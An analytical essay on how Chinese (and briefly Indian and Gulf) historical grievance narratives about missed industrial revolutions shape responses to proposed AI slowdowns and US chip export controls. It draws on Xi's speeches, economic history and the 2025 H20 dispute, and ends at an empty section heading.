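# Historical grievance narratives and a nation's willingness to accept AI restraint

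## What are historical grievance narratives, and what is AI restraint?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Two days later, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Beijing's response that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

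*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had just called for a faster build-up of defences against AI security risks. Beijing has its own worries about AI, so indifference to danger does not explain its reply to the CEO very well, and many writers on China look to history instead. Chinese pupils learn that their country missed the industrial revolution and suffered a century of defeats as a result. Indian officials recall colonial rule and, after it, foreign refusals to sell India nuclear, space and computing technology. Gulf leaders, too, speak of earlier technological revolutions that their region missed. All of them draw much the same lesson, that the nation must not miss AI. If that lesson really governs policy, it limits how much restraint these countries will accept,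 but the limit is different if governments decide on other grounds and add the history afterwards.

### The parts of a grievance narrative

A grievance narrative is a shared account of past harm or exclusion that carries a lesson about what the nation must do now, or what others now owe it. It has three parts: a past harm, a lesson and a present claim. In the Chinese case, the harm is the Century of Humiliation, China's name for the period from the First Opium War (1839) to 1949, when foreign powers defeated and exploited the country. The lesson is a saying that Chinese schoolchildren learn, "the backward will be beaten" (as translated by the Center for Strategic Translation). The claim is that China has a right to a place at the technological frontier and that nobody may keep it out.

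The parts of a grievance narrative can have separate origins. According to the magazine Asterisk, the saying goes back to a remark by Stalin in 1931, which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956. Later politicians attached it to the defeats of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912.

A memory becomes a grievance when it is tied to a claim in the present. Manjari Chatterjee Miller, in *Wronged by Empire* (2013), a study of Indian and Chinese foreign policy, argues that formerly colonised states want other countries to recognise them as victims, and that this wish comes with a "sense of entitlement" that shows in their pursuit of territory and status. Miller compared the wording of 2,545 speeches that national leaders gave at the United Nations between 1993 and 2007. Pardesi (2014), in a review titled *Miller, Wronged by Empire*, explains that former colonies used a measurably different vocabulary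 from other states, with a strong sense of victimisation, decades after most of them became independent. This is decent evidence that such narratives exist and last, but little evidence of their effects, since a leader risks almost nothing by giving a speech at the United Nations.

The strength of a grievance narrative does not follow from the size of the harm either. Britain ruled India outright, while no foreign power ever formally colonised China as a whole, yet Pardesi points out that India has no equivalent of the Century of Humiliation. *The uses and abuses of victimhood nationalism in international politics* (Lerner, 2019) finds narratives of national victimhood based on harms as unequal as the Holocaust and the decline of the American industrial middle class. Lerner also finds that people who tell such stories often direct the grievance at third parties who had no part in the original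 harm. This matters a good deal for AI, because Chinese grievance over the First Opium War, which Britain fought, could be directed at the United States, which now restricts China's access to advanced chips.

### "We were wronged" and "we failed to act"

Most of these stories mix two complaints that point to different policies. In a March 2002 talk on the Middle East, the historian Bernard Lewis expressed them as questions. People who see that things have gone badly can ask "What did we do wrong?", which leads to "How do we put it right?", or they can ask "Who did this to us?" Lewis (2002) dated the debate to the 1699 Treaty of Karlowitz, the first that victorious Christian enemies imposed on the Ottoman Empire. Reformers who asked what they had done wrong tried European-style armies, then factories, then written constitutions and elected assemblies. Lewis had only contempt for the question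 "Who did this to us?", which he said led to "neurotic fantasies and conspiracy theories".

Readers need not share the contempt for grievance narratives, since some of the complaints are accurate. Britain did go to war with China over the opium trade, and Washington does deny China chips. But an accurate complaint can still be a poor guide to policy.

The two complaints affect which limits on AI a country could accept. A government that thinks its predecessors failed to industrialize in the age of steam will fear delay. It will invest heavily, buy whatever it can from abroad, and dislike a slowdown even if it binds everyone. If a government instead thinks foreigners held its country back, it will fear foreign control. It will want its own chips and distrust rules that others drafted, but it will have less reason to object to a rule that it helped write and that treats all states alike.

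In the Chinese version, the country's failure to industrialise in time led to its mistreatment by foreign powers. In the school lesson that Asterisk describes, the Qing government closed the country off, missed the industrial revolution, and then suffered defeat and humiliation by Europeans and Japanese. Selina Xu, in The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, describes a popular memory in which foreign powers plundered China because it had industrialised slowly. A commentary in the state newspaper China Daily expresses the same fear of being late when it says that a leading innovator would not allow "hesitation to result in missed opportunities".

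### The four industrial revolutions

What these countries missed, in their own telling, was an industrial revolution, usually more than one. The usual division has four.

| Revolution | Approximate dates | Main technologies | Where it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | From the mid-18th century | Steam power | Britain |
| Second | From the mid-19th century | Electricity, modern steel, industrial chemicals | Europe and the United States |
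| Third | From the mid-20th century | Transistors, computers, later the internet | Mainly the United States |
| Fourth | From the 2010s | AI, with several other technologies | Still open |

The last row is partly a forecast. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in 2015 and 2016. Chinese officials prefer "a new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation", which the Center for Strategic Translation traces to a 2013 study session of the Communist Party's Politburo. The official phrase covers clean energy, biotechnology, new materials and quantum computing as well as AI, so calling AI the fourth revolution narrows its meaning. Xi Jinping has encouraged this narrower usage. In January 2026 he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’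 as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

Sources count the industrial revolutions differently. Tian (2025), who heads a Chinese AI think tank, groups generators, computers and the internet into a single American revolution, and expects China to lead the next one if it achieves breakthroughs in AI and robotics. Either way, each revolution has one leading country, first Britain and then the United States. The Center for Strategic Translation writes that Chinese leaders have noticed that the two dominant powers of the last three hundred years were also the leading innovators. This history is simplified, since German firms led much of the chemical industry in the second revolution, but it is easy to remember and makes AI look like China's first chance in centuries to join an industrial revolution early.

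### Three forms of AI restraint

AI restraint means any limit on building or using advanced AI, whether one state imposes it on another, several states agree on it or a state adopts it alone. Governments disagree about three forms of restraint.

One state can restrain another's AI development by denying it compute, the chips and processing power that advanced AI models need for training and use. A few countries dominate the supply of the best chips and of the machines that make them. Chip controls are export rules that deny or ration these goods to named countries. The targeted country has no say in the rules, and the country that imposes them loses some sales but does not limit its own AI development.

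States can also restrain AI by agreement, which needs consent from everyone it binds. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, proposes that the two governments begin by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research. A blog post, *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, goes much further and proposes that they negotiate a cap on the electrical capacity of new data centres.

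The remaining form is a general slowdown, in which leading developers, or all developers, advance AI capabilities more slowly or pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for the milder version, in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Slowdowns are difficult in practice without agreements. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that one proposal for a pause rests on the premise that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind and achieve little. The pause would therefore have to be simultaneous, verified and international, which in practice means that both the United States and China take part.

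Amodei asks for all three forms in his essay. He calls on companies to slow down, on democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, and on Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese reader who objects to the essay may be objecting to any one of these requests.

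A country can refuse foreign limits on AI and still set strict limits at home. China requires developers to submit their models to regulators before release, and some experts whom Xu cites consider its AI rules the most burdensome in the world. The grievance narratives are relevant mainly to restraint that foreigners propose or impose.

### When a limit discriminates

A discriminatory limit allows some states to do what it forbids others to do, or fixes an existing lead in place. An equal limit sets the same ceiling or ban for every state, though a rule that is equal in its wording can still be discriminatory in its effect.

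The standard example of discrimination in a treaty's wording is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which sorts its members into two classes by a date. The five states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises never to have nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civilian nuclear facilities. In return, the treaty affirms its right to peaceful nuclear technology. A latecomer, meaning a state that gains a technology after others have it and have begun to write rules for it, cannot qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, so a country that built its first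 bomb after the cutoff can join the treaty only by giving the bomb up.

Discrimination in effect is harder to see because the rule's wording is the same for every state. Suppose the leading state runs 40 gigawatts of AI data centres and a latecomer runs 10. A ban on further building leaves them at 40 and 10. A rule that lets each add 5 gigawatts leaves them at 45 and 15, with the same gap. Of the rules considered here, only a ceiling of 45 gigawatts on each state's total lets the latecomer catch up. The blog post's cap on new data centres would work like the second rule if both sides got the same allowance.

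The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear tests by all its members, but the states that had tested for decades kept what they had learned. Miller argues that India saw that treaty and the NPT as institutionalised discrimination. Supporters of an AI slowdown sometimes acknowledge a similar effect. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That would reassure an American politician, but in Beijing it reads as an admission that pacing would preserve the American lead.

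### How a narrative could matter, and the rival explanation

Such a history could contribute to a government's refusal of a limit in three ways. Leaders may believe it, and would then keep refusing even when refusal hurts them and nobody is watching. The public may believe it and punish leaders who ignore it, so a government privately willing to compromise does not dare to. Or diplomats may use it to bargain, because a country with a recognised injury can ask for more in return for its signature. In that case, their objections should fade once they are offered enough, unlike the objections of people who believe the history.

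Chinese people's reluctance to slow AI down may come from the layoffs of the late 1990s rather than from the Opium Wars. In Stanford figures cited by Asterisk, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45 percent of Americans. Asterisk attributes this enthusiasm mostly to recent history. Over 24 million workers in the state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and many Chinese came away with what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality, the fear that whoever misses the current opportunity has missed everything.

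The three routes also overlap. Lerner argues that politicians do manipulate stories of victimhood, but that the stories often work only because many listeners sincerely feel them. As a result, a diplomat who has used such stories for years to tell the public that foreign limits are humiliating can find it awkward to agree to one.

The rival explanation holds that a state's position in the AI race, not its history, decides its opinion of restraint. States in front favour rules that preserve their lead, while states behind refuse those rules until they have caught up, and both use whatever justification is available. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, report that most research on China's AI politics takes this kind of power-centred view. They reject it and argue that Chinese political culture, with its old ideal of the wise ruler who leads society towards a better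 order, drives the policy from within. Their argument is an interpretation of Chinese policy since 1949, and a reader could accept most of the facts in it and still prefer the power-centred account.

American behaviour gives the rival explanation some support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and Anthropic's chief executive wants slower progress combined with chip controls. President Trump dismissed the slowdown calls in September as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Fear of losing the race was enough to produce that refusal, without any memory of a missed industrial revolution.

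But if leaders and latecomers both refuse limits, a state's position alone explains rather little. To be useful, the theory has to predict that leaders will refuse limits that slow them down and latecomers will refuse limits that keep them behind. China is a poor test because it has both a history of humiliation and a rival ahead of it in chips, and either would lead it to give Washington the same answer. Better tests are states whose position changed while their history stayed the same, and latecomers that refused the same limits without a comparable history of humiliation.

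## What do Chinese leaders and scholars say about the industrial revolutions China missed?

In a speech to China's leading scientists and engineers on 9 June 2014, Xi Jinping brought up the anniversary of the war that Japan began in 1894, in which China lost the Qing dynasty's northern fleet and Taiwan. Both 1894 and 2014 were *jiawu* years in the traditional Chinese sixty-year cycle. In *习近平在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话*, Xi (2014) said that the Chinese had suffered in modern times as few nations ever had, until the Communist Party found the right road. To reach the end of that road, he said, China now had to become a great power in science and technology.

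In another passage, which appears in English in Chinascope's *Understanding “Made in China 2025”*, Xi called scientific and technological backwardness "one of the roots of China's falling behind and defeat". He wanted China to enter new fields of competition "at the beginning of their construction", so that it could become "an important rule maker". That may be the most useful line in the speech for AI restraint, because a government that hopes to write the rules has already accepted that there will be some, though it will not much like rules that others drafted before it entered the field.

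### From steam engines to AI in Xi's speeches

Xi began using the official phrase, "a new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation", at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on 30 September 2013. Science and Technology Daily's *把创新写在我们的旗帜上* (2017) reprints the passage in which he listed five features that industrial revolutions share: a new scientific theory, new tools of production, a wave of investment and jobs, a restructured economy, and a change in how people work and live. The first two roughly make up the "techno-scientific revolution", and the other three the "industrial transformation". The word "round" suggests a contest that starts again and gives the losers of earlier rounds another chance.

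At the same session Xi also gave an economic reason for pursuing innovation, which could justify the same policy without any reference to the Opium Wars. He argued that a country of more than a billion people could not keep growing by using ever more labour and raw materials because, unlike knowledge, materials run out.

AI was at first one item on a long list. When Xi addressed the scientists again on 28 May 2018, he listed it first among the new information technologies (Xi, 2021, *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation*). That October he told the Politburo that developing AI quickly would help decide whether China could seize the new revolution at all, in a remark quoted by the technology news site Laoyaoba. The Politburo held another session on AI in April 2025, under a title that put self-reliance and practical application first. *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), Beijing Institute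 of Technology's monthly reading guide for staff and students, made the report of that session compulsory and listed an essay by the computer scientist Gao Wen on seizing the "historic opportunity" of AI as optional.

On 20 January 2026 Xi spoke at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. According to Tom's Hardware, he called AI "epoch-making" and compared it to the industrial revolution. Neither the phrase nor the comparison is in the text that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in April, but Party journals often edit speeches before printing them, so Xi may well have said both. The printed version, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026), mentions AI briefly, as one of two changes that officials should watch, along with a shrinking population. Xi says that AI brings both opportunities and hidden dangers, and that officials should not all rush into new industries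 at once or throw away the old ones. He mentions foreign "suppression and containment" in a separate passage about fighting spirit.

When Xi told provincial leaders how to use their budgets, he expressed concern about waste and did not mention the missed revolutions. A single speech, mostly about a five-year plan, is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the history being used to inspire scientists while more ordinary considerations guide spending.

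In July, Xi adapted this history for a foreign audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) names the steam engine, electricity and the internet as inventions that moved humanity forward, but does not mention who missed them. Xi called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and asked countries to help the Global South and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The South China Morning Post used that last phrase in its headline (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). The word "new" implies an older injustice, which delegates from former colonies could identify for themselves. The speech presents China as a donor, offering developing countries 5,000 training places. Xi also asked for measures to "forestall loss of control", and compared AI to a fine horse that should run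 both fast and steadily.

### Two causes in one saying

Chinese children learn the saying that the backward will be beaten. It comes from a speech Stalin gave to Soviet industrial managers in February 1931, in which he rejected even a slight slowing of industrialisation. "To slacken the tempo would mean falling behind," he said, and those who fall behind get beaten. He then listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles and others who had beaten Russia. Few of the Chinese who repeat the saying today are likely to have this speech in mind, but the saying still implies that a country puts itself in danger by slowing down.

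The saying can be read as blaming both the victim, for being backward, and the attacker, for the beating. Chinascope summarises a version of the Century of Humiliation in which China had been among the world's leading countries for thousands of years before its fall. Like the school lesson, this version attributes the fall first to Qing complacency and second to foreign aggression.

Song Jian, a missile scientist who used to head the state commission for science and technology, reverses the school version, in which backwardness leads to war. He told an audience in Hong Kong that China had fought wars for a hundred years and had no time for science. Song (2009), in *科教兴国*, supports this with a list of conflicts from the First Opium War to 1949. But roughly two thirds of the entries are Chinese rebellions, coups and civil wars, so even by his list foreigners do not bear most of the blame.

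Beijing has drawn a policy from each cause: openness to remedy the Qing mistake, and self-reliance to remedy foreign power. Xi praised open-source AI in his Shanghai speech, and the title of the 2025 session calls for self-reliance. The two policies will conflict at some point, because a country that insists on making everything itself starts to resemble the closed Qing China in the textbook. American chip controls make this conflict easier to tolerate, since they let Beijing present self-reliance as forced on it by others.

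### AI as a new starting line

Scholars and engineers who apply this history to AI tend to talk more about China's opportunity than its past injury. Zhang Yaqin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, says in Global Times' *AI ushers in fourth industrial revolution* (2025) that China was "a follower or bystander" in the first three industrial revolutions and can be a leading force in the fourth. He cites the precedent of the mobile internet, where Chinese firms first copied American ones and then overtook them in many areas. Asked about the greatest risk in AI, he named fragmentation, in which geopolitics might split the field into separate systems, and called technical risks "manageable challenges". Someone who ranks the dangers this way will probably worry more about exclusion from foreign technology than about a hasty model release.

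Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, goes further. In China Daily's *China holds clear advantages in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2026), he puts China "on the same starting line as developed countries" and says it has the advantages of a large pool of talent, a huge home market and a well-developed industrial base. He gives the example of cars, where China invested heavily in conventional models for years and stayed behind, then took the lead by switching to electric ones, which he calls "overtaking by changing the track". He also admits that much of Chinese industry still uses the technology of the third, second or even first industrial revolution.

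Li Donghong of Tsinghua, whom Chinascope quotes, argues that a deep enough change in technology can cancel an old lead because it makes the accumulated skills and equipment of those ahead less valuable. Li adds that those in the lead are reluctant to give these up, while newcomers "travel light". Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, thinks that if China seizes this chance, the best technology and industry will be in China from then on.

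Li's argument works well for cars, because a battery and a motor replace the engine that German and Japanese firms had spent a century perfecting. It works less well for advanced AI, because the most capable models need the most advanced chips, a product of the third revolution in which the old leaders' experience still counts for a great deal. The argument is also awkward for Chinese diplomacy, because if China really is on the same starting line, a freeze that binds everybody would leave it level with the United States and would not discriminate against it. Beijing can't object that a freeze locks in an American lead without saying that China is behind. The two claims can both be true only if they refer to different parts of AI.

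Chinese lawmakers have also heard a more cautious history. Tan Tieniu, then a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI's repeated booms and disappointments (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He blamed several of the downturns on unrealistic goals and called AI a double-edged sword. But he also described governments and companies scrambling for the "commanding heights" of the new technology, so the lecture was not really a call for restraint.

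### Why did China industrialise late?

Economic historians have argued for decades over the causes given in the official account. Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who began publishing *Science and Civilisation in China* in 1954, asked why modern science developed in Europe when China had for many centuries been better at putting knowledge of nature to practical use. Lin answered this "Needham question" in *The Needham Puzzle* (1995). He argued that early inventions came mostly from the trial and error of farmers and craftsmen, so the most populous country produced the most. Later inventions, in his account, came from deliberate experiment, but China's ablest young men were memorising the Confucian classics for the civil service examinations.

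In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz doubted that much was wrong with China. He compared England with the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around Suzhou and Shanghai, and found them about equally prosperous until late in the eighteenth century. He thought Britain then pulled ahead largely because of two pieces of luck. Its coal was close to its workshops, while China's large deposits were in the north-west, far from the Delta. Britain could also get cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, which would have taken enormous areas of land to produce at home.

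Later scholars have judged the Delta less favourably. Broadberry, Guan and Li, in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), estimate that by 1750 even the richest part of China was clearly behind the richest parts of Europe. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), emphasises prices, arguing that high wages and cheap coal meant a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself in Britain but would have lost money in most other places.

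The accuracy of the official account depends on the industrial revolution in question. Foreign aggression cannot explain why China missed the first, because British mills and steam engines had been running for decades before the First Opium War. Qing closure is a weak explanation too. The dynasty did confine European trade to a single port from 1757, but France was far more open to British ideas and also industrialised later than Britain. If Pomeranz or Allen is right, a more curious emperor would probably have made little difference. The account is right about the consequence of missing that revolution. Britain brought an iron steamship, the *Nemesis*, to the First Opium War, and the Qing had nothing to match it.

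The account is much stronger for the second industrial revolution. Qing officials began building modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, so "closed" no longer describes China, but the effort was halting. Foreign powers made it harder. Treaties held Chinese tariffs to about 5 percent, and in 1895 Japan demanded an indemnity worth more than two years of government revenue. Japan industrialised under similar tariff treaties, which suggests that the quality of the government also mattered.

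The third revolution, that of transistors and computers, does not fit this account because it took place mostly after 1949, when the dynasty and the foreign armies had gone. Western embargoes and the break with the Soviet Union did keep technology out, but the Party also launched the Cultural Revolution, which closed universities, suspended their entrance examinations until 1977 and sent many scientists to work on farms. In his 2014 speech, Xi says the misfortunes ended when the Party found the right road, so he does not explain why China missed the most recent of these revolutions.

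China did not, in any of the three industrial revolutions, stand at or near the frontier and agree with its rivals to go more slowly. The history shows that a country can suffer terribly when its rivals industrialise and it doesn't, but provides very little evidence about what happens when a limit holds the rivals back too.

### Other lessons from the same revolutions

Some scholars draw a different warning from the same revolutions. Xu Chenggang, an economist then at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, argued in autumn 2017 that the damage industrial revolutions do always comes from people who overestimate and abuse a new technology. In *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI*, Xu called central planning the worst case. The first two industrial revolutions so impressed intellectuals that they thought people could now understand and direct a whole economy, and a third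 of the world's population lived under central planning at its height. Xu was alarmed to hear prominent people suggest that AI might make a planned economy work after all.

The Great Leap Forward, which Xu Chenggang leaves out, supports his argument. In 1958 Mao set out to overtake British steel production within fifteen years. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces while crops went unharvested, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The fear of being backward did more harm than any foreign army of the period. But Xu does not support calls to slow AI down. He thought it "a very good idea" to promote AI, and complained that state planners could only follow where others had led. He wanted to restrain governments and monopolies from using data to control society. He also noted that Chinese labour productivity was only 15 to 30 percent of the average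 in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and thought this mattered far more than leadership in any one industry.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers, develops a similar idea into a theory in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). He argues that nations gain less from inventing a major technology than from spreading it through their whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science than the United States and built sophisticated machine tools. America overtook them economically because it used such tools across far more industries. It could do so because it trained many mechanical engineers. A federal law gave land for universities in every state, and within a few decades the country went from fewer than 20 universities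 to more than a hundred. Ding expects AI to spread just as slowly, with perhaps four decades between the first advances and a visible effect on national productivity.

If he is right, slowing frontier AI would set China back less than the talk of missed revolutions implies. A two-year pause would take up a twentieth of those forty years, and factories, hospitals and schools could spend it learning to use the models they already had. China might even benefit. The Politburo's emphasis on application, Xi's advice not to throw away old industries and Lin's hopes for them all suggest that China is counting on wide use at least as much as on having the best model.

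The argument has limits, though. It covers a pause in building more capable models, but a cap on data centres or compute would also restrict the use of existing ones. AI may spread much faster than machine tools did. If AI systems come to do much of the research that improves AI, a small lead could grow quickly, which never happened with machine tools. My guess is that the argument's biggest gap is military.

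Ding's theory is about economic power, but the people who tell the story of the Opium Wars fear military defeat. A handful of steamships was enough for Britain to defeat China, long before steam had spread through the whole British economy.

### Hunger, layoffs and the last bus

Ordinary Chinese people have their own memories, some of which have little to do with the Qing. But Selina Xu's essay on Chinese attitudes to AI, also published by openDemocracy as *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, begins with the Opium Wars. She remembers watching a state television series as a child about how nine nations became great powers, and one of its lessons was industrialisation. She writes that both state and society feel they must not slow down, for fear of sliding back towards the Century of Humiliation.

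But the middle-aged technology entrepreneurs Selina Xu met talked about hunger. They had grown up eating meat once a year, or had earned $10 a month as university graduates, and they remembered the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution. In her account, they most fear that AI could return China to poverty and chaos, and they think this could happen if the country adopts it too slowly or too fast. These are a traveller's impressions of successful people, so they are limited evidence. Still, a fear of adopting AI too fast as well as too slowly leaves more room for restraint than the school saying does.

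According to Asterisk, between 7 and 9 million Chinese workers lost their jobs in nearly every year from 1998 to 2000, and the layoffs left many people afraid of missing the "last bus". Many of those left behind came to believe that only lazy or useless workers had been dismissed. Since then people have rushed to catch each new bus: English lessons around 2000, coding in the 2010s, and basic AI courses in 2023, for which more than 250,000 people paid. The state teaches every pupil about the Qing defeat but has censored most records of the layoffs or left them out of the official story.

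China's own government ordered the layoffs, not a foreign power, and people learned from them to keep up with their neighbours. This matters for AI restraint because a pause that applied to everyone would not leave any one person behind the others. But if foreigners seemed to have arranged the pause, it would still offend people because of the history they learned at school.

Some people in China have their own reasons for wanting AI to advance more slowly. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against the technology company Baidu's driverless taxis, writing in a letter that their trade was "on the brink of extinction". Selina Xu reports that the letter spread widely online, but the rollout continued.

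## How do these memories affect China's answer to chip controls?

The United States restricted sales to particular Chinese companies before it restricted whole classes of chip. In 2019 it put Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company, on a trade blacklist, and a year later it extended the ban to any firm worldwide that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them to China as a whole. The purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), was to keep the American lead and slow China's development of rival capabilities.

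BIS set technical thresholds, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, kept designing chips that fell just below them. When BIS blocked the A100 and H100, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which pass data to neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains that BIS concluded such chips were nearly as good as the best for training. BIS blocked those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20.

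In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy without licences. Most other countries, including India and the Gulf states, could buy up to a quota. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse licences. The rule explicitly discriminated between countries, and the next administration made a similar criticism when it withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Its withdrawal did not lift the restrictions on China.

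The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August approved them on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for the much better H200 case by case.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access to chips. Until then, American law governed only their sale. According to Financial Times reporting that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on banned chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips provide. BIS also formally deleted most of the three-tier rule, but it now requires licences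 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American companies there are exempt, so a Malaysian firm building a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence that a qualifying American competitor does not.

### Chokepoints and the right to develop

Chinese officials and newspapers often call the technologies that Washington denies China *qia bozi* technologies. The phrase means gripping somebody by the neck, and translators usually write "chokepoint" or "stranglehold". It became common in the spring of 2018, when Washington cut the telecommunications company ZTE off from American parts and nearly put it out of business. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily then ran a series on 35 technologies that China could not make well enough, among them chips and the lithography machines that print circuits on them.

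American officials use the same image about China. When the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into mineral imports in April 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in a BIS statement that foreign adversaries should not have a "chokehold on critical inputs". China dominates the processing of those minerals. The United States has no equivalent of the Century of Humiliation, and any country that relies on a rival for something essential will probably talk this way eventually. China's use of the word "chokepoint" is therefore poor evidence that the Opium Wars influence its policy.

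Xi's own language comes closer to a grievance. In March 2023 he accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China on all sides. That November he told President Biden that stifling China's technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. If development is a right, then a country that refuses to sell China chips wrongs the Chinese people as a whole and owes them something.

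China's ministries usually respond to new rules in drier language. A day after BIS announced the remote-access rule, a foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of American law outside America), and accused Washington of unjustly suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry complained about market rules, supply chains and a breach of what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry mentioned the Opium Wars or the missed industrial revolutions. A government without this history could have said nearly all of the same things if its companies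 had just lost access to rented chips.

### The "addicted" remark

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the next day that China would get only the "fourth best" chip, and that the idea was to sell enough of them that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). According to Quartz, he also said that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the United States had to keep one step ahead of what China could build.

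Lutnick's choice of word was unfortunate, given China's history with opium. In the 1830s British merchants sold Indian-grown opium in China, largely to pay for tea. In 1839 the Qing commissioner Lin Zexu destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it on the coast at Humen, and Britain sent a fleet. In an essay for openDemocracy, Selina Xu hears echoes of the Opium Wars in Lutnick's remark and points out that Huawei's campus is 19 miles from the beach at Humen. In this reading, Lutnick is the opium merchant, the H20 is the drug, and a Chinese regulator who tells companies to stop buying it is Lin Zexu, a national hero.

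The comparison fits what Lutnick said better than it fits American policy. Britain fought to force goods into China, while Washington mostly tries to keep goods out. Speechwriters can use the old injury to portray China as a victim whether foreigners insist on selling or refuse to sell, but nobody could predict from it alone which chips Beijing would want.

The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark "insulting", and that the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry then moved to restrict H20 purchases (summarised in TipRanks' *China moves to restrict sales of Nvidia H20 after Lutnick's remarks*). Within a week, according to Notebookcheck, the internet regulator had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. It did so through "window guidance", an informal instruction that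 Chinese firms know they should follow.

This may be the best example in the chip dispute of an old injury changing a decision. The regulators acted privately, so they were not just performing for the public, and their order hurt some of China's most important AI companies. But the account relies on unnamed people, and the Opium War comparison comes from writers, not from any official on the record. Being offered the "fourth best" would also insult any country, whatever its history. The timing doesn't help identify the regulators' motive either, because Nvidia's announcement and Lutnick's interview came a day apart, and regulators who disliked the sales for other reasons would have acted in the same week.

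China had reasons besides these memories to be wary of American chips. Members of Congress had proposed a law that would make exporters build location checks into advanced chips, and Chinese regulators opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia's H20 could be secretly tracked or shut down. ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025) records Nvidia's denial. A government may reasonably hesitate to run its economy on chips that a rival might be able to switch off.

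### Refusing the chips on offer

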